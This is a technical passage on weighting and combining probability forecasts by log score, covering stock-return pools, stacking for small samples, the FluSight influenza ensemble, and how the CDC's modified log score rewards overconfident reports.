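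The loss is nearly flat around the best weights, so errors in the weights raise it only a little. Equal weights on the three models with positive weight in the best pool gave a loss of 9,265.62, less than 1 nat above the minimum and slightly better than the weights fitted in real time. The comparison slightly favors equal weights, because those three models could be identified only in hindsight.

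### How the best model can get zero weight

Geweke and Amisano give an example with two outcomes and three models, which gave the actual outcomes these probabilities:

| Model | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Total log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.833 |
| B | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.303 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.303 |

A has the lowest loss of the three models. In a pair with either B or C, its best weight is 2/3, and the loss of the mixture is 1.715. But an equal mixture of B and C gives both outcomes a probability of 0.55, for a loss of 1.196. A gives each outcome a probability of 0.4, so its ratio to that mixture averages 0.727. Because this is below 1, any weight on A would raise the loss, and A's best weight is zero when all three models are available.

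This can't happen with two models, because the better of a pair always gets some weight. Geweke and Amisano also proved that a model with zero weight in every pair has zero weight in the full pool, so an analyst can use pairs to discard some models. Models that fail in one pair may still be useful, however. In another of their examples, the models gave four outcomes these densities:

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
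|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| E | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| F | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

In a mixture of only D and E, D gets no weight. When F is added, the best weights are one third each, because the average density is then exactly 1 for every outcome. Adding F makes D useful even though F is the worst of the three on its own.

Durham and Geweke (2014), in *Improving Asset Price Prediction When All Models are False*, found the same effect in real data. They fitted weights to 42 models of S&P 500 returns. By March 2010, the model with the lowest total loss had zero weight, while the model with the highest loss had a weight of 0.088. They compare the mixture to a portfolio of shares, in which a share with a low average return can be worth holding because it rises when others fall. A weight measures what a model adds to the other models in the mixture, so adding a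 new model can change every weight even if the old models' forecasts stay the same.

### What a pool reveals about better models

If a mixture beats all its members, a better model than any of them exists, because the mixture is itself a model. Geweke and Amisano used a simulation to show how much more a better model might gain.

In the simulation, each value comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 1 if the previous value was positive and −1 if it was negative. Two models ignore the previous value and each forecast with a single normal distribution, whose mean must be at least 1 in one model and at most −1 in the other. When fitted to a long series, the models have means of 1 and −1, and both have a variance of 3 because each must also cover the values around the other's mean.

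| Forecast | Expected log loss |
|---|---|
| Either model alone | 1.974 |
| Equal mixture of the two fitted models | 1.866 |
| Mixture with its weights, means and variances fitted together | 1.756 |
| The true process | 1.419 |

The pool uses the two fitted models unchanged, with their wide spreads. A mixture fitted as a single model can do better by reducing both variances to 1, since each component then has to cover only its own half of the values. In the long run such a mixture is never worse than the pool, because the pool is a special case of it. But Durham and Geweke note that models of this kind require far more analysis and computation.

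The jointly fitted mixture still falls 0.337 nats short of the truth because it ignores the previous value. The sign of that value identifies which of the two distributions will generate the next one, and 0.337 nats is the mutual information between the generating distribution and the outcome. No weights on models that ignore the previous value can close this gap. For the S&P 500, a better model could therefore have gained at least as much over t-GARCH as the pool's 52.67 nats in the same period.

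### Fitted weights against equal weights

Economists have long known that elaborate combinations of forecasts often do no better than a simple average. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) reports that no single explanation has won general acceptance, and that most of those proposed apply only to forecasts of a single number judged by squared error. The question for probability forecasts is whether weights fitted to the log score can beat equal weights in practice. Three studies on US data allow a comparison:

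| Study | Forecasts scored | Best single model | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durham and Geweke | 4,596 daily returns | −3.287 | −3.292 | −3.294 |
| Geweke and Amisano | 179 quarters of seven economic series | 6.107 | 5.803 | 5.801 |
| Vasnev and Pauwels | 67 interest rate decisions | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The figures are average log losses, which are comparable only within a row. Durham and Geweke's are negative because they measured returns as fractions. In each row, moving from the best model to an equal mixture reduced the loss more than moving from equal to fitted weights. In the last row, fitted weights did slightly worse than equal weights.

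Durham and Geweke's 42 models drew on three sources of information about volatility: past daily returns, returns over five-minute intervals, and the VIX, an index of expected volatility derived from option prices. From 1992 to March 2010, they used only information available on the day. The fitted weights had a total loss 7.35 nats lower than equal weights, which made the actual returns about 0.16 per cent more probable per day on average. The Bayesian mixture's total loss was 27 nats higher than that of equal weights. It repeatedly shifted nearly all its weight from one group of models to another, which would be strange if one of the models were true.

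Geweke and Amisano's macroeconomic study combined three types of model that central banks use. Two are statistical. A vector autoregression predicts each series from recent values of all the series, and a dynamic factor model summarises many series by a few common factors. The third type derives its forecasts from a theory of how households and firms behave. The fitted weights in the table were chosen with hindsight, yet they beat equal weights by only 0.002 nats per quarter. Over the whole period, both mixtures made the actual figures about 36 per cent more probable per quarter than the best single model did.

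Equal weights did worse between 1985 and 2007, when the economy was unusually stable. Their loss was 4.493, compared with 4.477 for the vector autoregression alone and 4.388 for the best weights in hindsight. Over the full period, the vector autoregression did the worst of the three.

In *Practical considerations for optimal weights in density forecast combination*, Vasnev and Pauwels (2013) used a much shorter record to forecast whether the US Federal Reserve would cut, hold or raise its interest rate at each meeting from May 2002 to April 2010. Each of their four models used one economic indicator. For the first 41 of the 67 meetings, the fitted weights gave all the weight to the model that used unemployment claims, which finished third of the four. Weighting each model in inverse proportion to its average loss was simpler and did best, with a loss of 0.83. Averaging the four models' forecasts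 worked far better than using all four indicators in a single model, which had a loss of 1.40.

Such one-sided weights are common in short records. After one outcome, the model that gave it more probability gets all the weight. Vasnev and Pauwels considered two outcomes and two models whose probabilities never differ by more than 10 per cent. They calculated that if all such differences are equally likely, both models get positive weight in only 2.9 per cent of cases.

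Whether fitted weights do better than equal weights depends on how much the forecasters differ in quality. *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* (Diebold, Shin and Zhang, 2022) simulates 20 forecasters, with 20 past outcomes to fit the weights. When all the forecasters were equally good, fitted weights had an average log loss of 1.31 nats and equal weights 1.15. When half of them had much noisier information, the loss was still 1.31 for fitted weights but rose to 1.65 for equal weights.

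Diebold and colleagues propose a compromise, a penalty for weights far from equal. Its loss in the simulation was 1.15 with equally good forecasters and 1.20 with unequal ones, but they chose the strength of the penalty with hindsight, so these figures are the best the method could achieve. They then applied several such penalties to the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, which collects probabilities for euro-area inflation. The resulting mixtures beat even the forecaster who turned out best. Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone (2012), in *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, had found that weights fitted to the log score were workable on the same survey even with many forecasters, provided the weights were positive and summed to one.

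A theoretical result helps explain why fitted weights make so little difference when there are plenty of data. According to *The Impact of Sampling Variability on Estimated Combinations of Distributional Forecasts* (2022), the uncertainty in a mixture's measured accuracy comes only from error in fitting the individual models, not the weights. The loss is flat near the best weights, so small errors in the weights hardly change it. The models' own parameters were not chosen to minimise the mixture's loss, so errors in them matter more. This reasoning holds only if the fitted weights are already close to the best ones, which may take more than a few dozen forecasts.

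Equal weights are not always safe either. Jore, Mitchell and colleagues (2007), in *Combining Forecast Densities from VARs with Uncertain Instabilities*, studied forecasts of output, prices and interest rates. Equally weighted averages of pairs of models had given good single-number forecasts, but did not give accurate probability densities. Pauwels, Radchenko and Vasnev (2020) found that averaging densities of financial returns often removes much of their skewness and their heavy tails. Investors may need those features to estimate the chance of a large loss, so Pauwels and colleagues add constraints to weights fitted to the log score.

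For rules such as the Brier score, Krüger shows that if all forecasters are equally good on average, the best fixed weights maximise the forecasters' expected disagreement. Under one further condition, these weights are equal. He considers equal quality a plausible default when the track record is short.

Recent work has not shown that fitted weights are generally better than equal weights. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), a handbook, quotes a study that found "only a very modest case" for anything other than equal weights. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, describes equal weights as robust and stable, and reports evidence that fitted weights do worse when the data record is short but work when it is long.

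Some newer studies fit weights to other measures. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) combined 90 methods of forecasting two measures of the risk of large losses on the FTSE 100 index of UK shares. Simple methods received more weight when the weights were chosen to minimise the combination's loss than when they were based on each method's own score. The weaker models of the S&P 500 showed a similar pattern. *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026) criticises most research for fitting weights to statistical scores and seldom considering the decisions that depend on the forecasts. For a shop deciding how much stock to hold, the weights that give the lowest log loss may not give the lowest costs.

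## Small samples: weights fitted to held-out data

Geweke and Amisano could fit their weights to thousands of days of scored forecasts. Many analysts have only a few dozen observations, and must use them both to fit the models and to choose the weights. If they choose the weights on the same data they used to fit the models, they will favour the most flexible model, even when a simpler one would predict new data better.

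A small example uses five measurements: 0.9, −0.4, 1.3, −0.8 and 0.5. Model A is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, both fixed in advance. Model B has the same standard deviation, but its mean is estimated from the data, which gives 0.3.

| Measurement | Density under A | Density under B, fitted to all five | Density under B, fitted to the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.266 | 0.333 | 0.301 |
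| −0.4 | 0.368 | 0.312 | 0.272 |
| 1.3 | 0.171 | 0.242 | 0.183 |
| −0.8 | 0.290 | 0.218 | 0.155 |
| 0.5 | 0.352 | 0.391 | 0.387 |
| Total log loss | 6.370 | 6.145 | 7.017 |

When we fit B to all five measurements, its loss on them can't be higher than A's, because the fit could have set B's mean to 0. The mixture with the lowest loss on these data puts all its weight on B. More flexibility makes the problem worse. A model with a separate mean and spread for each measurement could lower its loss without limit and still not help predict the sixth.

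In the last column, each model predicts each measurement from the other four, which removes this advantage. B's loss rises by 0.872 nats from its training value to 7.017, and the best mixture now puts all its weight on A. Akaike's information criterion, a standard correction for overfitting, adds one nat to the total loss for each fitted parameter and agrees with this leave-one-out method in large samples.

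### Leave-one-out stacking

Stacking means choosing mixture weights on held-out data. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) traces the idea to a 1992 paper by Wolpert. Early versions averaged single-number predictions. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, extended it to whole probability distributions, with the log score as their preferred criterion. The procedure has three steps:

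1. Leave out observation i, fit each model k to the rest, and record the density pᵢₖ that the model gives to observation i. Repeat for every observation.
2. Find the non-negative weights, summing to one, that minimise −Σᵢ ln(Σₖ wₖ pᵢₖ).
3. Fit every model again to all the observations, and average their forecasts with these weights.

The second step is the same convex problem as for the stock returns. Under mild conditions, the weights again approach the best fixed weights as the sample grows.

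The first step can be slow, since 15 models and 200 observations require 3,000 fits. Yao and colleagues use a shortcut for Bayesian models, whose fitting produces a large sample of plausible parameter values. They reweight each value by one over the density it gave to observation i, which cancels that observation's influence. Because a few values can get very large weights, Yao and colleagues smooth the largest fifth of the weights. They refit the model where a diagnostic shows the approximation is unreliable. Another option is to leave out a fifth of the data at a time, which takes only five fits per model, but each fit uses less data.

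### Whether the true model is on the list

Yao and colleagues distinguish three situations, following a 1994 book by Bernardo and Smith.

In the M-closed setting, one of the candidate models generated the data, but the analyst doesn't know which. Bayesian model averaging is then the best method, provided the prior probabilities are right. Yao (2019), in *Bayesian Aggregation*, points out that stacking gives the same answer here. The Bayesian weights minimize expected log loss under the analyst's own beliefs.

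In the second, M-complete, the analyst believes a full model but leaves it off the list because it is too slow to compute or too hard to explain. They can calculate each mixture's expected loss under the full model and weight the simpler models accordingly. Yao notes that anyone who can build such a model, and a useful one, probably doesn't need to average others.

In the third case, M-open, the true process is not among the candidate models and nobody can write it down. The analyst has no distribution for calculating expected losses, so they use held-out observations in place of future ones. Yao considers this the norm outside computer simulations.

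Bayesian weights settle on a single model when none is true. They can also be sensitive to the priors for the models' parameters, even when the true model is on the list. A model's weight depends on the probability it gave to all the data, including the first observation, which it forecasts from the prior alone. Suppose a parameter probably lies between −1 and 1, and the analyst gives it a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10. Increasing the standard deviation to 100 hardly changes the fitted model, but it cuts the model's posterior probability roughly tenfold, as 2.3 extra nats of loss would. Leave-one-out forecasts barely change, because each one uses all the other observations.

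### Eight candidates, none of them true

In one of Yao and colleagues' simulations, the data come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The eight candidates are normal distributions with the same standard deviation and integer means from 1 to 8. The samples ranged from 3 to 200 observations, and the team averaged the scores over 500 repetitions with 200 new test points. The candidates have no parameters to fit, so only the weighting methods differ.

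Stacking had a better log score than Bayesian averaging except in extremely small samples. The distributions themselves determine the expected losses in the long run:

| Forecast | Expected log loss |
|---|---|
| True distribution | 1.419 |
| Stacking (0.62 on mean 3, 0.38 on mean 4) | 1.430 |
| Bayesian averaging, or the best single model (mean 3) | 1.499 |
| Mean 4 alone | 1.599 |
| Equal weights on all eight | 2.102 |

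Selecting a single model is also risky in small samples. The candidate with mean 4 has a lower total loss than the one with mean 3 whenever the sample average is above 3.5. This happens in 35 per cent of samples of 15, and still in 8 per cent of samples of 200.

The list of candidates also affects how well equal weights perform. They did well on stock returns and economic series, but they do badly here because most of the candidates are far from the truth.

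### The same model entered several times

Yao and colleagues then fixed the sample size at 15 and added more and more copies of the candidate with mean 4. Bayesian averaging gave that candidate more weight and forecast worse, while stacking's score stayed the same apart from numerical noise.

Suppose the sample average is 3.4. With one copy of each candidate, Bayesian averaging gives the mean-4 candidate a weight of 0.18. With the same data, ten copies of that candidate get a total weight of 0.69, and a hundred get 0.96. Each copy starts with the same prior weight as any other model, so a model's total prior weight grows with the number of times the analyst enters it. Equal weights have the same flaw. Under stacking, copies add no new mixtures to choose from, so they share the weight that a single copy would have had.

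An analyst can also correct the Bayesian prior by giving less weight to models that resemble one another. This requires deciding how similar the models are, which is harder when they are near-copies.

### Regressions with and without the true model

In another simulation, 15 predictors each had a small effect on the outcome and together explained 80 per cent of its variance. Yao and colleagues drew samples of 5 to 200 observations, used two lists of candidate models, and repeated each setting 100 times.

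The first list had 15 models with one predictor each, so it did not include the true model. Stacking had the best log score even in small samples. Bayesian averaging did better than selecting one model, but this advantage disappeared as the sample grew and its weight concentrated on one model.

In the second list, model k used the first k predictors, so the last model was the true one. With large samples, stacking and most other methods put all the weight on it. Bayesian averaging did much worse, although it is designed for this situation, and Yao and colleagues blame the priors on the parameters. With 200 observations and a prior standard deviation of 10, including the last predictor adds about 5 nats of loss through the prior, while the better fit typically reduces the loss by about 2. Bayesian averaging therefore gives more weight to a smaller, wrong model.

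Stacking was unstable in the smallest samples. Yao and colleagues found that their leave-one-out estimates were poor with fewer than five observations per parameter and left this problem for later work.

A mixture whose weights and parameters were fitted together has a long-run advantage over stacking, but it predicted worse in every setting with three candidate regressions and 4 to 50 observations. It also took about 30 times longer to compute.

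### Penalising models that overfit

Vassend (2026), in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions*, proposes a method for small samples. It starts from each model's optimism, which is its total log loss on new data minus its total log loss on the training data. Cross-validation can estimate this. Each model gets a starting weight oₖ proportional to exp(−optimism), and the final weights minimise

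Σₖ wₖ ln(wₖ/oₖ) − Σᵢ ln(Σₖ wₖ pₖ(yᵢ)),

where pₖ is model k fitted to all the data. The first term is the divergence of the final weights from the starting weights, and the second is the mixture's loss on the training data.

For the five measurements, A has an optimism of zero and B has 0.872, so the starting weights are 0.705 and 0.295. The methods then give:

| Method | Weight on A | Weight on B |
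|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss on the training data | 0 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out stacking | 1 | 0 |
| Proportional to exp(−total held-out loss) | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Vassend's method | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Five measurements are weak evidence about which model is better, and only the last two methods reflect this. In large samples, the exponential weights concentrate on one model, as Bayesian weights do, while the weights from Vassend's method approach those of stacking because the loss on the data outweighs the first term.

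Vassend tested the method on regressions with 10 randomly chosen models and 10 to 200 observations, repeated 1,000 times. With very small samples, the method and the exponential weights both had much smaller squared errors than stacking. With larger samples, the method matched stacking, and both beat the exponential weights. The method's weights also varied less from sample to sample.

A second test combined six machine-learning methods on 12 public data sets. Some of the resulting log losses are:

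| Data set | Observations | Vassend's method | Stacking | Exponential weights | Regularised stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical cancer | 65 | 0.270 | 0.287 | 0.272 | 0.298 |
| Fertility | 99 | 0.275 | 0.286 | 0.283 | 0.303 |
| Breast cancer | 682 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.102 | 0.106 |
| Wine quality | 1,599 | 0.418 | 0.415 | 0.418 | 0.411 |
| Income | 30,161 | 0.326 | 0.321 | 0.345 | 0.335 |
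| Average of all 12 | | 0.337 | 0.341 | 0.344 | 0.345 |

The regularised version combines the six forecasts with an elastic net, a regression that penalises large coefficients. Two other regularised versions also did worse than plain stacking on average. The one based on logistic regression had a loss of 0.705 on the cervical cancer data, which is higher than the loss from giving every case a probability of 0.5.

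Vassend's method was best on nine of the 12 data sets, but its advantage over stacking exceeded 0.01 nats only on the two smallest. The comparison leaves out equal weights, the hardest method to beat in many earlier studies. None of the regularised versions pulled the weights towards equality, so the results are not evidence against that kind of penalty.

Vassend also repeated Yao and colleagues' regressions with one predictor per model. Stacking performed much as before, but with fewer than 100 observations, weights based on exponentiated held-out loss, averaged over resampled data, performed better. Stacking had performed better in the original experiment, and Vassend could not find the cause of the discrepancy.

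### Fitting the weights to another score

An analyst who cares most about large losses might fit the weights to a score that emphasizes them. Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, studied when this helps on new data. They pooled three simple time-series models, none of which was the true model, and fitted the weights to only 50 observations at a time.

When the random shocks in the simulated series followed a normal distribution, as the models assumed, fitting to the log score gave the best results on all six measures, including those for the tails. When the shocks were skewed, fitting to the score of interest usually worked best. For example, fitting to a score for the highest fifth of outcomes cut the average loss on that score from 0.374 to 0.347. But it also raised the ordinary log loss from 1.479 to 1.772, because the forecasts were much worse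 for other outcomes.

Martin and colleagues conclude that fitting to a chosen score helps when the models are wrong but flexible enough to respond to it. A single model with its mean fixed at zero gained almost nothing from fitting to a tail score, because it could not shift towards extreme outcomes. In simulations and on stock returns, pools usually gained less than single models, because averaging had already made the forecasts more flexible.

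### How many observations and how many models

If the best mixture gives positive weight to m models, fitting those weights to n held-out observations raises the expected log loss above that of the best mixture by about (m − 1)/(2n) nats per forecast, once n is large enough for the fitted weights to be stable. In the simulation with eight candidates, the best mixture uses two models and beats the best single one by 0.069 nats, so stacking should beat that model after about seven observations, or somewhat more because other candidates can get weight by chance. The S&P 500 pool used three models and gained only 0.007 nats per day over the best of them, so it would need about 140 days.

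*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (Bhide, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares Bayesian averaging with stacking on three tasks, predicting US counties' yearly losses from wildfires, inland floods and hurricanes. A language model wrote 250 candidate models for each task, and each task had 20 counties for training and 10 for testing. Bayesian averaging gave one model a weight of at least 0.998 in every task. Stacking, with a penalty for moving away from the Bayesian weights, divided the weight between two or three models.

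However, the two methods had almost identical log losses on the test counties. Stacking was 0.025 nats better on wildfires and 0.016 worse on hurricanes, and the methods tied on floods. Stacking's weights better reflected what 20 observations can show, but they did not improve the forecasts.

Yao recommends using a few carefully built models that differ as much as possible, rather than a long list of weak ones. Wadsworth and Niemi (2025), in *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior*, handle uncertainty in the weights by putting a prior on them, which can pull them towards equality when data are scarce. In their simulations, this gave better forecasts than equal weights or Bayesian averaging, though they fitted and evaluated the weights with a score that, unlike the logarithmic score, rewards forecasts for placing probability near the observed value.

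The evidence against plain stacking is therefore strongest below about 100 observations, where a penalty or prior on the weights is a sensible precaution. On the ten data sets with more than 290 observations in Vassend's test, the choice between stacking and the divergence-based method made little difference, at most 0.007 nats.

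## Influenza in the United States: 21 models and a modified log score

The comparisons of weights on stock returns and small data sets used only past outcomes. In 2017 the FluSight Network, a collaboration of four research groups, ran a harder test. It fitted weights for 21 influenza models to seven past seasons, fixed them before the next season began, and sent the combined forecast to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) every week. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts* (Reich, McGowan and colleagues, 2019) reports how this mixture, which it calls an ensemble, performed. But the CDC graded forecasts with a log score modified in a way that rewards forecasters for claiming more certainty than they have.

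### The forecasts

The CDC began its annual forecasting contest, FluSight, in the 2013/14 season. The forecasts concerned the percentage of visits to doctors in which the patient had an influenza-like illness. More than 2,800 health care providers supplied the data, and the CDC published the percentage each week, one to two weeks late, for the whole country and ten regions.

In 2017/18 teams forecast seven quantities for each of these 11 areas. Four were the percentages one, two, three and four weeks after the latest published figure. Because of the delay, "one week ahead" meant the week before the forecast. The other three were the week the season started, the week it peaked and the percentage at the peak. A season starts in the first of three consecutive weeks with a percentage at or above a regional baseline.

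Each forecast was a list of probabilities. Forecasts of timing had one for each week. Forecasts of percentages had one for each of 131 bins, with a bin for each step of 0.1 percentage points up to about 13 per cent and one for anything higher.

### Five ways to weight 21 models

The four groups contributed between one and nine models each. Seven of the 21 simulate how infection spreads between people, and most of the others are statistical models fitted to past percentages. Six also use other data, such as weather or Google searches, and two are baselines that use only data from earlier seasons. For every week of the seven seasons from 2010/11 to 2016/17, the groups produced the forecasts their models would have made, using, as far as they could, only data available at the time.

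Choosing a single model from these records would have been risky, because ten models each had at least one season in which they beat the model with the best seven-season average.

Before comparing the models' records, the network specified five weighting schemes. The simplest gave all the models equal weight. The other four fitted one set of weights for everything, separate sets for the weekly and seasonal targets, a set for each of the seven targets, and a set for each target in each area.

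The network fitted the weights with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, a general method for problems with a hidden variable. Here the hidden variable is which model generated each outcome, as in the simulated river where a coin chose the model. Each round has two steps:

1. Treat the current weights as prior probabilities and use Bayes' rule to work out, for each outcome separately, how probable it is that each model generated it.
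2. Set each model's new weight to the average of these probabilities over all the outcomes.

If pₖᵢ is the probability model k gave to outcome i, and mᵢ is the mixture's probability for it, a round changes the weights to

new wₖ = wₖ × average over i of (pₖᵢ / mᵢ).

Bayesian model averaging multiplies the evidence from all the outcomes, whereas EM averages it, so several models can keep some weight. The weights stop changing when the average ratio is one for every model that still has weight, which is also the condition for the best weights in the stock-return pools. In the example of the twenty springs, model A gave a flood a probability of 0.9, model B gave it 0.2, and the river flooded twelve times. A's weight starts at 0.5, rises to 0.535, 0.553, 0.562 and 0.567 in the first four rounds, and approaches the best value of 4/7, or 0.571.

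To compare the weighting schemes, the network left out one season at a time, fitted the weights to the other six and scored the mixture on the season left out. Leaving out single weeks would not have been enough, because all the forecasts of a region's peak in one season concern the same outcome.

Reich and colleagues report each result as the exponential of the average log score. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the forecasts gave to the range of values around the actual outcome that the CDC counted as correct.

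| Sets of weights | Weights free to vary | Mean probability | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for everything | 20 | 0.400 | 0.916 |
| One for weekly targets, one for seasonal | 40 | 0.406 | 0.901 |
| One for each target | 140 | 0.404 | 0.906 |
| One for each target in each area | 1,540 | 0.400 | 0.916 |

The margins are small, and the most detailed scheme did no better than a single set of weights. That scheme's weights for the peak week in one region depended on only six past peaks, one for each season in the fitting data. The network had announced that it would enter whichever scheme did best in this test, so it chose the one with two sets of weights and refitted them to all seven seasons.

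Eight models had final weights above 0.001 for the weekly targets, and six did for the seasonal targets. Eleven models exceeded 0.001 for at least one of the two target types, including at least one model from every group. The largest weekly weight, 0.42, went to a model from the Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University. The six seasonal weights above 0.001 were more even, ranging from 0.11 to 0.26.

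Delphi-Stat, the most accurate of the 21 models, got zero weight under every fitted scheme. It was a combination of other Delphi models also on the list, so the ensemble could weight those models directly. Suppose Delphi-Stat had been an equal mixture of models X and Y. Putting 0.4 on it would have been the same as putting 0.2 on each of them, so removing it would not have made the ensemble any worse. If the best mixture included X but not Y, any weight on Delphi-Stat would have made the forecasts worse. As in the stock-return pools, a model's weight does not measure its quality. Some groups contributed rough models that they expected to do poorly alone, to cover weak spots in the others.

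### The 2017/18 season

The season that followed was one of the most severe in 15 years. In some regions, including New York and New Jersey, the peak was more than 20 per cent higher than any on record. All the models assumed to some degree that the future would resemble the past, so the season was a hard test for them.

The ensemble's mean probability fell to 0.337, but it was higher than that of any of the 21 models. It was also higher than the 0.321 of the CDC's own ensemble, a simple average of 28 models that teams had submitted to the contest. The corresponding log losses are 1.088 and 1.136, a difference of 0.049 nats, so the fitted ensemble gave about 5 per cent more probability to the values that counted as correct. In Durham and Geweke's work on stock returns, fitted weights had improved far less on equal weights.

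The comparison with the CDC's average does not isolate the effect of the weights, because more than two thirds of the CDC's 28 models were not in the network's list. Equal weights on the network's own 21 models are a better benchmark, and Reich and colleagues report that the fitted weights beat them in both the seven past seasons and the live one. Still, the live test covers a single season, in which the results for 11 neighbouring areas and successive weeks depend heavily on one another.

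The ensemble came second out of 29 entries, behind an ensemble of human judgments. According to *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*, the winning team had also had the highest skill in each of the three previous seasons.

Reich and colleagues compared the ensemble with the CDC's average and with the best past model from each group, across all 77 combinations of target and area. The ensemble was the most consistent of the six forecasts. It was the only one that never came last, and it came second to last only twice. It was much less useful early on. Between six and four weeks before the peak, it gave the eventual peak percentage a probability of only about 0.05, a log loss of 3.0. From the peak week onwards the probability was above 0.70, a loss below 0.36, but by then officials needed the forecast less.

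The CDC adopted the fitted ensemble as its main forecast for 2018/19. Reich and colleagues say the method suits seasonal diseases with several years of records. In a new pandemic, there may be no past forecasts to fit the weights to. In that case, they suggest using a simple average or updating the weights as the outbreak develops, though updating requires reliable real-time data.

### Counting near misses as correct

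The CDC judged its first contest qualitatively. It introduced a logarithmic score in 2014/15 and settled on a modified version before the 2015/16 season. The modified score adds up the probabilities assigned to the actual outcome and to nearby values before taking the logarithm.

CDC's *Forecast Evaluation*, the rules for an early contest, gives the example of a forecaster who assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 to the season starting in weeks 44, 45 and 46. The season starts in week 45. The score uses the sum of the three probabilities, 0.6, so the loss is 0.511 instead of the 1.204 that 0.3 alone would give.

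In the 2015/16 contest, which *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* describes, this window covered one bin on either side of the outcome for every target. By 2017/18 it still covered one week on either side for timing targets, but for percentage targets it covered half a percentage point on either side, a total of 11 bins. A wider window makes it easier to get credit. A forecaster who knew nothing and spread probability evenly over the 131 bins would usually have 0.084 inside the 11-bin window, compared with 0.008 on the exact outcome.

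### Why the modified score rewards false certainty

The simplest example in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (Bracher, 2019) concerns a forecaster who believes that influenza will peak in week 3, 4 or 5, each with probability 1/3. If they report this belief and the peak comes in week 4, the window covers all three weeks and the loss is zero. If the peak comes in week 3 or week 5, the window covers only two of them and the loss is −ln(2/3) = 0.405. The expected loss is 0.270, a log score of −0.270. If they instead claim to be certain of week 4, the window includes week 4 whichever of the three weeks the peak comes in, so the loss is always zero.

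The ordinary log loss creates the opposite incentive, because the expected loss is 1.099 nats for an honest forecaster and infinite for one who claims certainty.

Bracher proved that the modified score is the ordinary log score of a blurred forecast. Let d be the number of bins the window covers on each side. To blur a forecast, replace each probability with the average of itself and its d neighbours on either side:

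blurred pₜ = (pₜ₋d + … + pₜ + … + pₜ₊d) / (2d + 1).

The sum in brackets is the probability inside the window when outcome t occurs. The modified log loss is therefore the ordinary log loss of the blurred forecast, minus ln(2d + 1). This constant is the same for every forecast, so it doesn't affect what a forecaster should report. If the forecast has probability near the ends of the scale, empty bins must be added there first so that blurring loses none of it.

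Since the ordinary rule is proper, the expected loss is lowest when the blurred report equals the forecaster's belief. Blurring makes an honest report too wide. The best report minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the belief and the blurred report.

In the example, the honest report blurs to 1/9, 2/9, 1/3, 2/9 and 1/9 on weeks 2 to 6. Its divergence from the belief is 0.270, which is all of the expected loss. A report that puts all its probability on week 4 blurs to 1/3 on each of weeks 3, 4 and 5. This equals the belief, so the divergence is zero.

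Bracher's other examples show how strange the best report can be:

| Belief about weeks 2 to 6 | Best report | Expected loss if honest | Expected loss of best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12, 1/4, 1/3, 1/4, 1/12 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 on weeks 3, 4, 5 | 0.447 | 0.375 |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/2 on week 3, 1/2 on week 5 | 0.637 | 0.462 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.125, 0.05, 0.025 | 0.91 on week 3, 0.09 on week 5 | 0.417 | 0.256 |

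In the middle row, the forecaster does best by giving no probability to week 4, the week they think most likely. In the last row, they do best by claiming to be nearly sure of week 3, though they believe its chance is 0.2.

To see whether this matters in practice, Bracher computed the best report for each 2016/17 national forecast from a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the strongest in the contest, treating the team's forecast as its belief. The average loss fell from 0.30 to 0.19 for one week ahead, and by between 0.03 and 0.07 for the other six targets. For percentages, the best reports were rows of spikes with gaps between them, which would be of little use to health officials. The average gain over the seven targets was 0.06 nats, slightly more than the 0.049 that separated the fitted ensemble from the CDC's simple average a season later. The two figures cover different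 seasons and areas, but they suggest that such reports could have changed the order of the leading entries.

Bracher strongly doubted that anyone had gamed the score on purpose. But forecasters often use cross-validation to tune a model to the contest's measure, and could exploit the flaw without knowing it.

Fitting weights to the modified score carries the same risk. Suppose one model always gives weeks 3, 4 and 5 a probability of 1/3 each, and these probabilities are correct, while another always gives week 4 a probability of 1. Fitting to the ordinary log score would eventually give all the weight to the first model, but fitting to the modified score would give it all to the second. The FluSight Network fitted its weights to the modified score, but the evidence that this harmed its forecasts is weak. Most of the groups had tuned their own models to the ordinary score. The ensemble's forecasts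 of the peak were somewhat too narrow in 2017/18, but in the seven earlier seasons they were often too wide. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* (2018) describes the safer practice of choosing ensemble weights with the ordinary score even when the contest uses the modified one.

### The case for the modified score

Bracher had raised the objection in a letter to a journal. In a published reply about the usefulness of different scoring rules in public health, Reich and several colleagues argued that the modified score is easier to interpret. An official planning for a busy month needs to know whether about 4 per cent of visits will be for influenza-like illness, and the difference between 4.1 and 4.2 hardly matters. The exponential of the modified score is the average probability a forecast gave to values close enough for this purpose.

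The modified score is also less sensitive to revisions of the data. If the CDC corrects a percentage from 4.1 to 4.2, the window keeps ten of its 11 bins, while the ordinary score switches to a different bin.

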